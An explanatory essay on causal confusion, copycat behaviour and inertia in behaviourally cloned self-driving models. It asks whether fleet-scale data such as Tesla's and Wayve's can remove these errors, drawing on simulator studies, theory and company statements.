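# Does fleet-scale driving data cure causal confusion in end-to-end self-driving?

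## How a car learns by copying drivers, and the errors this produces

In end-to-end self-driving, one trained neural network, called an end-to-end model, turns a car's sensor input into a driving path or into steering, throttle and brake commands. The older approach uses separate modules: one detects objects, the next predicts where they will go, and the last plans the car's path, often with hand-written rules. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, traces the single-network idea to ALVINN, a 1988 system that steered using a camera and a laser range finder. One advantage the survey lists for end-to-end models is that scaling up training may be enough to improve the whole system.

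The carmaker Tesla, the British driving-software developer Wayve and Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo have each suggested that driving improves in this way as the data grows to millions of recordings. A hard test of this idea is a family of errors in which a car that learns by copying people can learn the right behaviour for the wrong reason.

### Learning from recordings

Behavioural cloning teaches a car to copy drivers by training a model to predict what a human driver did next from what the car observed. While a person drives, the car records its camera images, its speed and what the driver does with the wheel and pedals. Developers cut these recordings into clips, which usually last some tens of seconds. At thirty seconds each, a million clips come to about 8,300 hours of driving. Each moment in a clip supplies a training example that pairs an observation with the corresponding action.

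Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, write the training problem as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \ell\big(\pi(o_i, c_i; \theta),\, a_i\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is what the car observed at moment $i$, $c_i$ is a route command such as "take the next left", and $a_i$ is the driver's action. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps observations to actions, and $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the predicted action is from the recorded one. Training computes the loss on a batch of examples, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this with the next batch. The loss depends only on how closely the predicted action matches the recording, so the formula has no term for pedestrians, red lights or the driver's reasons.

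Behavioural cloning treats every example as an independent draw from one fixed collection, but when the model drives, each steering command changes the next camera image and therefore the next command. If the model steers slightly too far to the right, the next image comes from nearer the kerb than human drivers usually go. The model has few examples from there, so its next error is likely to be larger. The gap between the situations in the training data and those the model's own driving leads it into is called covariate shift. Codevilla and colleagues prepared for it by pushing their demonstrator's steering off course at random moments, then training on the corrections but not the drift.

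### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

There are two broad ways to test how well the model copies drivers. Open-loop evaluation compares the model's predicted path with the path the human took, on recordings kept out of training, without letting the model drive. Closed-loop evaluation lets the model drive, in simulation or on the road, so its actions affect what it observes next.

Open-loop tests need few resources and are repeatable, but they score the model only in situations the human driver got into. According to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover. They also give lower scores to sound driving that differs from the recording. In Chen and colleagues' example of a merge, going at once and going a little later may both be fine, but the test penalises whichever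 the human did not choose.

A method can match human drivers' paths closely and still drive poorly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven published methods on both kinds of score. The method whose paths lay closest to the human's came second from last when it had to drive in simulation. The rank correlation between path error and driving score was −0.36, which with seven methods is statistically indistinguishable from no relation. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, predicts closed-loop results better. It plays out one four-second plan among recorded traffic and scores collisions, lane departures and progress. Across eight methods, its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop results.

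Even a score that ranks methods well may reveal little about which cues a model uses. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) describes a small network with no camera or laser input. It receives 21 numbers: the car's recent positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a turn command that the developers computed from where the car went next. The network was competitive on nuScenes, a widely used set of real driving recordings. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports a similar result without the past positions, and attributes it to an unbalanced dataset in which the car's future path can mostly be predicted from its present motion.

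NAVSIM filters out trivial scenes to try to close that loophole. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced a strong planner's camera view of the current scene with stored features from earlier drives past the same place. These features gave the planner the road layout but no information about the traffic around it. It still scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, against 93.7 with cameras and 94.8 for the human driver. This is partly because the test covers only four seconds, so if the car is already braking at the start, its motion is a clue to the stop ahead. The same substitution lowered scores far more on two closed-loop benchmarks.

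### The right action for the wrong reason

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, gave the standard illustration of how a copied policy goes wrong. Take two identical networks and train them on the same drives. One receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, the other the same image with the dashboard masked. On the dashboard is a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes.

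The dashboard brake light comes on just after the driver presses the brake and stays on until the driver releases it. In the recordings, "brake if the light is on" is therefore right in almost every frame, and a network can reach a low training loss with that rule alone. The rule fails only in the first frame of each stop, before the light comes on, when the driver has to notice the pedestrian. On the road, a network following this rule never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after the network brakes, and the network brakes only when the light is on. The network that cannot see the dashboard cannot learn this rule and has to base its braking on the pedestrian. This is a thought experiment, but every step in it is ordinary behavioural cloning.

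The light is a spurious cue, meaning an input that goes along with the right action in the training data but is not the reason for it. Causal confusion occurs when a policy trained by copying drivers relies on spurious cues instead of the real reasons for the drivers' actions. (de Haan and colleagues also call this "causal misidentification".) *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as the common cause of the braking and the light. Held-out recordings do not expose the mistake, because a human was braking in those too and the light tracks the braking just as closely. An intervention would expose it, because switching the light on by hand would not make the driver brake.

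de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five small control problems, three of them Atari games. They trained pairs of policies on the same demonstrations and gave one of each pair an extra input, the demonstrator's previous action. In the games this was a digit printed in a corner of the screen. Without the digit, scores climbed towards the demonstrator's as the number of demonstrations grew. With it, the policy needed many more demonstrations to get there or never did. In Pong the policy with the digit predicted the demonstrator's moves better than its twin and played worse.

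A measurement from another of the five shows how strongly such a cue can correlate with the demonstrator's actions. In MountainCar, a toy problem about getting a weak car up a hill, two inputs determine those actions. They shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the chosen action. The previous action, which has no effect on the choice, shared 0.654 bits, so ranking the inputs by correlation alone would put it above one of the true causes.

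De Haan and colleagues reprinted driving results that Dequan Wang and others had obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy received the overhead view and the car's past positions, and the other received only the overhead view.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
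| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

With more information, the model copied drivers more closely but drove worse. Results varied widely between runs (6.49 ± 5.72 collisions), and the experiment did not isolate which part of the history made the driving worse. The result is suggestive evidence of causal confusion, and it fits a pattern that was already well known. Chen and colleagues list work from Yann LeCun's group among the earliest reports of the problem. That group's system steered from a single camera frame to avoid it.

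### Copycat behaviour and inertia

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) identifies the most common form of causal confusion, copycat behaviour, in which the model repeats the previous action because consecutive actions are nearly always alike. Its example is a car waiting at a red light. If 0 is brake and 1 is throttle, the driver's actions are 0, 0, 0, … 0, 1, 1, 1. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only once in this sequence, even though a thirty-second wait at ten frames a second contains some 300 frames. But when that policy drives the car, its own previous action is always to brake, so it never leaves the junction.

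A network can learn to repeat the driver's previous action even if it is never given that action as an input, because two successive camera frames are enough to work out whether the car was moving, and so roughly what the driver was doing. Wen and colleagues argue that this copycat behaviour appears when actions are strongly correlated over time and past actions are easy to recover from the input.

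They checked this on six simulated robot-control tasks with policies that received the last two observations. For each task, they trained a separate small network to guess the next action from the previous nine. The copied policy's actions were easier to guess than the expert's in all six tasks, with an error about eight times smaller on Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot. Some copied policies for a running robot never started to move from rest. Still, policies that received two observations did better than those that received one in five of the six tasks, probably because a single observation didn't show how fast the robot was moving.

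The Hopper results also show that a policy can predict the expert's actions better and still perform worse. Wen and colleagues trained a variant that discards surplus information about the last action. Its error in predicting the expert's next action was about ten times that of the plain copy, but it earned more than twice the reward (683 against 293). Newer policies still copy their last action. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone controller that copied its last velocity command and, when the command was withheld, relied on the measured velocity instead.

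Inertia is copycat behaviour at standstill, where the car stays stopped when it should move off. Codevilla and colleagues, who described it in driving, attributed it to the link between low speed and no acceleration. In the recordings, a stationary car almost always stays stationary for the next instant, so a network that receives the car's speed can learn to stay stopped because the car is stopped. They counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stood still, with no attempt at throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, required fifteen seconds, so rates from different papers are not directly comparable. Samsami and colleagues also point out that a policy that presses the throttle more readily gets stuck less but hits more cars.

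### An early test of whether volume helps

Codevilla and colleagues ran the first experiment directly relevant to fleet data. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, they copied a driving program that had perfect information about the simulated town. It kept to 35 km/h on straights, slowed to about 15 km/h for turns, and never overtook or changed lane. They recorded more than 400 hours of driving and filtered them down to 100, all from one town with 2.9 km of road and recorded in four kinds of weather.

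The test, NoCrash, was closed-loop. Each model had to complete 25 routes in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic, and an attempt failed if the model ran out of time or had a collision above a fixed force. They ran the test in the training town and a second town, in both familiar and new weather. They trained models on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, four times for each amount, from different random starting points.

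In most scenarios the best models had trained on 10 hours of data. The advantage of the smaller dataset was clearest in dense traffic and in unfamiliar conditions. The share of episodes lost to inertia rose as the data grew, even though the network was also trained to predict the car's speed from the image, which was meant to weaken the shortcut. Codevilla and colleagues plot the inertia rates without giving the figures, but they tabulate timeouts, which include inertia. The table below shows timeouts in the empty town as a percentage of episodes.

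| Test condition | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Timeout, 10 hours | Timeout, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97 | 96 | 1 | 2 |
| New weather | 99 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| New town | 66 | 72 | 13 | 8 |
| New town and new weather | 91 | 55 | 4 | 42 |

The last row shows the best-known result. With no other traffic, a tenfold increase in data raised the share of runs that ran out of time from 4% to 42%. The row above it shows the opposite trend. The 10-hour model also did better in the new town with new weather than in the new town with old weather, which is odd and suggests some caution about any single cell. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same model twelve times and found that the random seed alone could change success rates in traffic by up to 42%.

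The evidence that more data increases inertia is stronger than the evidence that it lowers success. Among models without pre-training on ordinary photographs, those trained on 100 hours of driving were the most successful, though still less successful than the pre-trained 10-hour models, and inertia again became more prominent with more data. Going from 10 to 100 hours cut the share of red lights the model ran from 47% to 27% in the training town, but raised it from 64% to 78% in the new town with new weather.

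Codevilla and colleagues found that copied driving got worse with more data, which they attribute to the data's variety growing more slowly than its volume. A hundred hours on the same 2.9 km of road includes a lot of waiting at the same few lights. The experiment was small by present standards, with a modest network that copied an automated driver, but it matters historically as the first clear measurement of this effect.

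### Two errors that look the same from outside

A car that stays stopped at a green light may be stuck through inertia, or it may have misread the light as red. Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish these causes on the NoCrash benchmark in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*. In an empty town used in training, a plain network that received the car's speed as input failed through inertia in 17% of episodes. Adding a stage that first decides whether to stop or go, trained on the actual causes for stopping, reduced this to 1%.

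They then examined 50 episodes in which the improved model still got stuck at traffic lights. For each, they took the part of the image that most influenced the decision and found the most similar patches in the training data. When the car was stuck at a green light, those patches contained a red light in 56% of cases, a pedestrian crossing in 18% and a vehicle in 3%. This suggests that most of what looked like inertia was perception error, though resemblance between patches is indirect evidence. Perception errors would surely make up a smaller share in a model without the extra stage, which had already removed most of the true inertia. Still, a count of stationary cars overstates causal confusion by some unknown amount.

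A failure in a situation the model never met in training can also look like causal confusion. Chen and colleagues treat such situations separately as the long tail, the rare and varied events that matter most for safety and hardly appear in recordings of everyday driving. A car that stops for good in front of a police officer waving it through a junction with dead traffic lights may see perfectly well and have learned no false cues, but it lacks examples of that situation. Under causal confusion, the examples were there and the real reason for the driver's action was visible in the image, but the network learned to rely on something else that fitted the recordings equally well. Changing one thing at a time can separate the two cases. If a stuck car moves off when a tester alters only the speed reading, that reading was keeping it stopped.

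More recordings clearly supply more rare events and more pictures of traffic lights, but it is less clear that they help a model tell a cause from something that merely occurs alongside it. Codevilla and colleagues stopped at 100 hours of driving, which leaves open whether causal confusion, copycat behaviour and inertia shrink when the data grows from hundreds of hours to hundreds of thousands.

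## Which of these errors more data can remove

If a spurious cue and the driver's real reason always point to the same action, more data from the same source will not help a model stop relying on the cue. If they sometimes point to different actions, more data helps, though perhaps slowly. But if the model detects the real reason imperfectly, even the best possible imitator should use the cue, and more data of the same kind does not change that.

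### When the cue and the cause never disagree

If a cue accompanies the right action in every training example, a rule based on the cue and a rule based on the cause make the same predictions on that data. Their losses stay equal even if a developer adds another million clips with the same pattern, so which rule the network learns depends on which is easier to learn.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, produced this situation with a robot arm. They fine-tuned a general-purpose robot model on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera position and instruction. When they combined one set's camera position with the other set's instruction, the robot did the task that had gone with that camera position in training, regardless of the instruction.

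Volume did not prevent a similar error in models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of more than a million robot episodes. In a simulated test, Xing and colleagues asked three such models to put a spoon on a towel. All three went to pick up a Coke can, a task that appears only in a different part of the collection. The trouble, they argue, is that the collection consists of many separate datasets with little variety inside each and little overlap between them. For two datasets that share nothing, they derive

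$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

Here $u$ is something that matters to the action, such as the instruction, and $v$ is something that does not, such as the camera position. $\bar{I}$ measures how well one factor predicts the other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and $C$ is the total variety of both factors within both datasets, in bits. If each dataset has only one instruction and one camera position, $C$ is 0 and $\bar{I}$ is 1. With two equally common values of each factor in each dataset, $C$ is 4 and $\bar{I}$ falls to 0.5. The formula does not include the number of recordings.

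This kind of variety only weakens the link, because the camera position still reveals which dataset an example came from. Overlap between the datasets can remove it. In a second result, the upper limit on $\bar{I}$ falls to zero when both datasets cover the same instructions and camera positions. A fleet of similar cars on many roads probably has far more overlap than a pool of laboratory datasets, so a cue should agree perfectly with the cause less often.

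Better statistical tests on the same recordings may not help either. De Haan and colleagues used MountainCar to try a standard test of whether an input still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. The two true causes carried 0.013 and 0.019 bits, and the irrelevant input carried 0.027. By this test, none of the three would count as a cause. The test fails because the previous state and action almost entirely determine the present state, as they do in much of driving. De Haan and colleagues conclude that only an intervention can show which inputs are causes.

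### When they sometimes disagree

Most of the cues in the previous section occasionally fail to match the cause, as the brake light does at the start of each stop. The 30-second stop at a red light in the earlier example is 300 frames. A thousand such stops give about 1,000 frames in which the car moves off and 299,000 in which it stays put. A million stops give the model a thousand times as many counterexamples, but they are still 1 frame in 300.

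If the model can read the light perfectly, "go on green" makes no errors and "repeat the last action" makes one in 300, so enough data and a flexible enough network should favour the right rule. The difference in error is small, though. In *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue that training favours a copycat policy, which repeats the last action, whenever the share of frames in which the action changes is smaller than the error of the policy that drives best. They admit that the argument is not fully rigorous, since some other policy might both drive well and fit the data better. It does explain why a large dataset does not prevent copying by itself, because the two rates being compared can both stay the same as the dataset grows. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) adds that copycat policies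 also have low loss on held-out recordings, so the problem is not overfitting, which more data usually fixes.

Selecting training examples directly changes the share in which a misleading cue accompanies an action. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that has to pull a book from a shelf, sideways if nothing lies on top of it and upwards otherwise. The two movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but each appeared more often with one background colour. When tested against the colour that usually accompanied the sideways pull, the robot succeeded 44% of the time, often dragging the book out from under another one. Success rose to 84% after the developers traced the problem to the demonstrations and rebalanced the dataset.

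Driving results also support this, though less directly. *CausalDrive* (2026) ranked clips by how much the driver's behaviour added to a nominal plan, and training on highly ranked clips gave better NAVSIM scores than training on random ones. This shows that selection makes data more useful, though NAVSIM does not test which cues a model uses. For robots, *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) states the general rule that more data reduces shortcuts only when it adds the relevant variation. So how a company such as Tesla selects its clips matters at least as much as how many it has.

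### When the model detects the cause imperfectly

The red-light example also shows why even unlimited data may not remove inertia. The figures here are invented. As before, the stop lasts 300 frames. The model identifies the light correctly 95% of the time, and the driver moves off as soon as it turns green. The model's input also shows that the car was stationary a moment ago.

Now the model gets a green reading. Either the light has just changed, which happens in 1 frame of 300, or the light is still red and the model has misread it, which happens in 5% of the other 299. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the driver moves now:

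$$P(\text{move}) = \frac{0.95 \times \frac{1}{300}}{0.95 \times \frac{1}{300} + 0.05 \times \frac{299}{300}} \approx 0.06$$

A model that takes the most likely action therefore stays stopped even when the light is green and it reads the light as green. This also gives a lower training loss, because repeating the last action makes one error per stop, while obeying every green reading makes about 15. More data makes the estimate of the 6% probability more precise but does not change the probability itself.

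The table varies the example. The last column counts the frames per stop in which the model misreads a red light as green.

| Change | Accuracy of reading | Share of move-off frames in training | Chance that the driver moves | Likeliest action | Red frames misread per stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 1 in 300 | 6% | Stay | 15 |
| Better perception | 99.9% | 1 in 300 | 77% | Go | 0.3 |
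| More move-off frames | 95% | 1 in 10 | 68% | Go | 15 |

Scale can help here by improving perception. The model's most likely action flips once it misreads fewer than about 1 frame in 300, the same threshold as in Wen and colleagues' condition. More data and larger models plausibly improve the reading of traffic lights, so fleet data could push a model past that point. Even then, it would not drive safely. At 99.9% accuracy, this model would start on about one red light in four, because the training loss penalizes starting on red and missing a green equally.

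Oversampling the move-off frames gets the car moving without improving its perception, but the car then sets off whenever it misreads a red light. The first of those 15 misreadings comes on average two seconds into the stop. Wen and colleagues saw a milder version of this trade-off when they gave extra weight to frames in which the driver's action changed. In CARLA's dense traffic, the weighting raised the success rate of a model with a history of frames from 33% to 43%, only as high as that of a model given a single frame and the car's speed. When they hid the speed from both, the weighted model reached 37% and the single-frame model 9%. But when they set the weights too high, the model fitted ordinary frames badly and sometimes failed to keep to its lane.

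The example is simplified. It treats misreadings as independent, but a light that is hard to read in one frame is usually hard to read in the next. It also assumes that the driver reacts instantly and that the model uses only one frame of evidence, when a real model could wait for several green readings in a row.

Under the other assumptions, waiting for more green readings does not help. In the recordings the driver always leaves on the first green frame, so a car that is still stationary must have been at a red light until now. An ideal imitator will therefore treat every earlier green reading as an error, and after twenty of them the chance that the light is green is still 6%. If the model used only the readings and ignored that the car had stood still, the chance would be about 57% after two green readings and 96% after three. The problem is smaller if drivers take time to react. With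 a one-second delay, each stop contains about ten frames with a green light and a stationary car, from which a model can learn that a run of green readings comes before moving off.

The general explanation, given by Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), is that a cloned policy treats its own past actions as if the expert had chosen them. The expert's actions were evidence about something the expert knew and the model does not, but the model's own actions are not. They tested this with a game in which one of five levers is correct. The expert knows which, and the learner gets only noisy feedback after each pull. In some settings the cloned learner chose a lever at random and pulled it for 2,000 steps, ignoring the feedback, so it was right only one time in five. Small changes in the noise could make the difference between success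 and failure. A learner trained on the results of its own pulls matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. Cloning worked in more settings when the expert made more mistakes, because the demonstrations then looked more like the learner's own experience, which is a small argument for recording ordinary drivers as well as excellent ones.

A gap between what the demonstrator and the model can see also limits larger driving systems. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) note that a simulator can supply almost unlimited demonstrations, yet models that copy them still drive unreliably. Their demonstrator was a program with access to the simulator's exact state, so it braked for pedestrians whom the model's cameras could not see. They restricted it to what the cameras covered and made it drive more cautiously at night and in heavy rain. With the same model and amount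 of data, the driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on 2 km routes, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on a benchmark of much shorter routes.

Human drivers cannot see through walls, so the gap between what the driver and the model can see is presumably smaller in fleet data. Nguyen and colleagues also found that their models steered aggressively towards the next navigation point, ignoring hazards in between, even in clear weather and light traffic. This finding may apply better to fleet data. Changing how the model received the route reduced the problem, which suggests that stronger perception is not always enough.

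### When covariate shift yields to data

These cases overlap with the older question of when a cloned policy's small errors grow into large ones. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) divides problems into three regimes. Suppose a policy errs on a share $\epsilon$ of moments and drives for $T$ moments. If errors did not lead to more errors, the total would be about $T\epsilon$. In the worst case for cloning, covariate shift raises it to $T^2\epsilon$. For a minute of driving at 10 decisions a second and an error rate of 0.1%, the totals are 0.6 and 360 wrong decisions.

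In the easy regime, the model can represent the driver's policy exactly. Enough data can then reduce $\epsilon$ to zero, leaving no error to compound, so the advice is to collect as much data as possible and use a broad enough model. Spencer and colleagues found that most standard benchmarks fall in this regime. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning came within the expert's margin of error on nearly all of their seven control tasks.

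In the hard regime, the model cannot represent the driver's policy and gets into situations that the driver never visits. The $T^2\epsilon$ growth is unavoidable unless someone can show the model what to do in those situations. The usual method is DAgger, in which the model drives, an expert labels the right action at each point it reaches, and the model trains on those labels.

They call the regime between these the Goldilocks regime. The model is still imperfect, but every situation it will reach appears in the recordings, if only rarely. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which the model visits a situation more often than drivers do. Cloning's error is then at most about $TC\epsilon$. Developers can remove the factor $C$ without further help from drivers by using a simulator to see where the model goes and giving those recorded situations more weight.

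This most naturally describes what a fleet offers. Among millions of clips, some show a driver drifting towards the kerb or braking too late, and $C$ falls as these situations enter the data. But $C$ stays large for a car that has sat at a green light for ten seconds, because drivers seldom do this and a model with inertia often does.

Spencer and colleagues also dispute that causal confusion is a separate problem. They argue that in de Haan and colleagues' experiments the model could observe everything that influenced the expert, so cloning would find the right policy given unlimited data covering every situation. On this view, the failures come from too little data or too limited a model, and Spencer and colleagues report reasonable results after repeating the experiments with different models and better optimisation. They agree, however, that cloning fails even with infinite data if the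 expert acts on something the model cannot observe. The disagreement is therefore about whether a car's sensors and network recover everything that human drivers respond to, which depends on perception as much as on data.

### Theoretical arguments for and against a cure by scale

The best mathematical case for scale comes from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave the expert's action. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the gap between model and expert is then at most of order

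$$\frac{H \log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $H$ is the length of the task in steps, $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent. The older analysis had $H^2$ in place of $H$. Doubling the length of a drive thus doubles the demonstrations needed instead of quadrupling them, and without further assumptions even access to a live expert cannot do better. All of this requires that the expert's policy be among those the model can represent.

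When the model cannot represent the expert's policy, the guarantee weakens. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi et al., 2025) proves that any method that trains by predicting the next step must then, in the worst case, amplify errors in proportion to the length of the task. The light that the model misreads 5% of the time is an example. More data does not remove that error, though a model that reads the light better might.

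Steering and speed raise a further difficulty because they vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a simple, smooth policy learned only from demonstrations can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system. It also shows that a more complex policy, such as one that commits to several actions at a time, can avoid this problem, and that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible situations. This second result is a reason to prefer data from a large and varied fleet to a larger number of near-identical trips.

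There is also a theoretical argument for diverse data. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. A car that drove well in every country, in all weathers and with every spurious correlation broken could not be relying on those correlations. But the theorem does not show that training on varied recordings will produce such performance, and the changes it considers are interventions, which passive recordings contain only by chance.

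Larger models could help by making weak signals usable. A distant green light takes up a few pixels, while the car's speed is a single clean number, and a small network may never extract enough from the pixels to rely on them instead. Evidence that more data reduces the harm from extra history comes from robot arms. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 policies with histories of different lengths, on half, all and twice the usual number of demonstrations. On two of three tasks that need no memory, long histories lowered success when data was scarce. The drop shrank as the data grew, and on one task it was no longer statistically significant at twice the usual amount. The network design also mattered, as one popular design failed badly with long histories and another did not. Agarwal and colleagues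 suspect overfitting, contrary to the usual account of copycat behaviour. If they are right about their own policies, more data is the right remedy.

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* that recent robot policies often make too little use of past actions, which suggests that copying may be less of a danger than it was.

Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, are less optimistic about data because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so no collection can cover them all. They trained robot policies to keep track of progress through a task, such as how many buttons the robot had already pressed. When the robot acted on its own, the tracking error grew 7.2-fold for policies that predicted short runs of actions and 2.9-fold for those that predicted longer runs. Training one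 policy explicitly to predict the number of buttons pressed improved its accuracy on unseen human demonstrations, but on the robot's own attempts it reduced accuracy from 86% to 18% and the success rate from 56% to 19%. Driving needs less long-term memory than these tasks, and a fleet records far more data than a robotics laboratory, so the argument about coverage is weaker for cars.

### What each case predicts as data grows

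The three cases imply different curves if a developer keeps adding clips and measures failures caused by the cue.

| Relation between cue and cause | Failures as similar data grows | What else should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| They never disagree in the recordings | No change | New sources that separate the two, or an intervention |
| They sometimes disagree, and the model can detect the cause well | Gradual fall | Selecting or upweighting the disagreements |
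| The model detects the cause imperfectly | Levelling off, with a drop if perception passes a threshold | Better perception, or training on the model's own driving |

Error on held-out human recordings can fall with more data in all three cases, so a smooth scaling curve for that error does not distinguish them. In the last row, failures can even rise. A model trained on more data comes closer to the best imitator, and in the red-light example the best imitator never moves. This is one possible explanation for the growth in inertia that Codevilla and colleagues measured. They attribute it to a lack of variety in the data, and if they are right, data from a more varied fleet would have done better.

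## What Tesla and Wayve say their fleet data achieves

Tesla and Wayve can both draw on far more driving data than any university laboratory, and both train on a selection of it. That selection bears directly on causal confusion, and both companies have discussed it publicly, Tesla at greater length. Tesla makes Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver assistance system for its own cars. Wayve sells driving software to carmakers, including Nissan.

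### Tesla's switch to one network

Before version 12, FSD used neural networks to perceive the road and a large body of hand-written code to decide how to drive. 42how's *End-to-End*, a Chinese trade report that draws on Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, traces the change to December 2022, when the engineer Dhaval Shroff told Musk about a planner that learned from human driving. Shroff described it as like ChatGPT for cars. Over a few months, the project processed 10 million clips from customers' cars, and Musk tried the result in Palo Alto in April 2023.

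Customers began to receive version 12 in early 2024. In the release notes, which Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* reprinted, Tesla wrote that one neural network, which it had trained on "millions of video clips", now did the city driving that had previously taken more than 300,000 lines of C++ code. The notes for version 12.4.3, which Tessie's *Version 2024.15.15* (2024) lists under July 2024, repeat the sentence with only the product's name changed. Since both versions say "millions", readers can't tell whether or how much the dataset grew in those months. In that sentence, Tesla describes how it built the system and makes no claim about inertia or spurious cues.

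Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI software, gives two main reasons why the company prefers a single network. "The gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs," he wrote in a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. This means that training can use an error in the steering to correct every layer of the network, back to the ones that read the cameras. His other reason is that a network can learn judgements from drivers that are very hard to write as rules. For example, if a large puddle covers one side of a two-way road and the oncoming lane is empty for a long way ahead, a person knows at once that it is fine to go round. A rule would have to weigh driving through the water against the risk of using the wrong lane, for every road and speed.

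That is a good argument for copying people, but the same freedom lets the network learn spurious cues. A programmer who writes "stop if the light is red" has decided that the light matters and the car's recent speed does not. Nobody makes that decision for an end-to-end network, so it learns to rely on whatever inputs best predict what the driver did.

### Musk's figures for how many clips it takes

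On Tesla's earnings call of 19 July 2023, Musk told investors that with a neural net, "at a million training examples it barely works" (GuruFocus, *Q2 2023 Tesla Inc Earnings Call Transcript*, 2023). At two million it "slightly works", at three million the team starts to be impressed, and at ten million "it becomes incredible". He concluded that there was no substitute for a massive amount of data, and that Tesla had more cars collecting it than anyone else.

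This is the closest Tesla's public account comes to comparing data sizes, but it is rough because Musk did not name the network or the task and gave no measurements for his four grades. 42how cites a similar figure from the biography, which says Tesla's team found that the planner needed at least a million clips to work well and did better at around 1.5 million.

These remarks are hardly comparable with Codevilla and colleagues' finding that success fell and inertia rose as training data grew from 10 to 100 hours of driving. A hundred hours is about 12,000 thirty-second clips, and the smallest dataset Musk mentioned is roughly eighty times that size. It also covers a great many roads, while Codevilla and colleagues used one small simulated town. A network of the kind Musk described would presumably not have worked at all on the amount of data they used.

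Musk's descriptions also give little evidence about which cues the network uses. A network that goes from "barely works" to "incredible" may have been trained on more rare situations or learned to see traffic lights better. It may also have learned to drive well in ordinary traffic while still relying on its own recent motion, which is usually a good guide. Musk was talking about driving in general and didn't mention cars that fail to move off or brake for the wrong reason.

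### How Tesla chooses clips

Tesla has always selected which of the fleet's recordings to train on. According to 42how, it hired annotators in Buffalo, New York, to score clips, and Musk's instruction was to look for the way a five-star Uber driver would handle the situation. In August 2023, Musk livestreamed a drive in a prototype of version 12. InsideEVs' *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* reports him as saying that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving. Tesla Oracle (2023), an enthusiast site, also reports from the same drive that when the network handles a scenario badly, Tesla gives it more clips of that scenario.

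Of the practices Musk has described, the last has the best chance of reducing inertia. If the car hesitates at green lights, adding clips of drivers leaving green lights raises the share of frames in which "stay stopped because we are stopped" is wrong. The drawback, as in the red-light example, is that a car that sometimes misreads a red light will set off on some of those misreadings.

Preferring excellent drivers also leaves gaps in the data. These drivers seldom drift towards the kerb or sit through half a green light, so their clips seldom show how to recover from those situations, and a network that makes mistakes needs such examples. Tesla may make up for this with other kinds of clip, but a rule of "good drivers only", taken literally, would make covariate shift worse.

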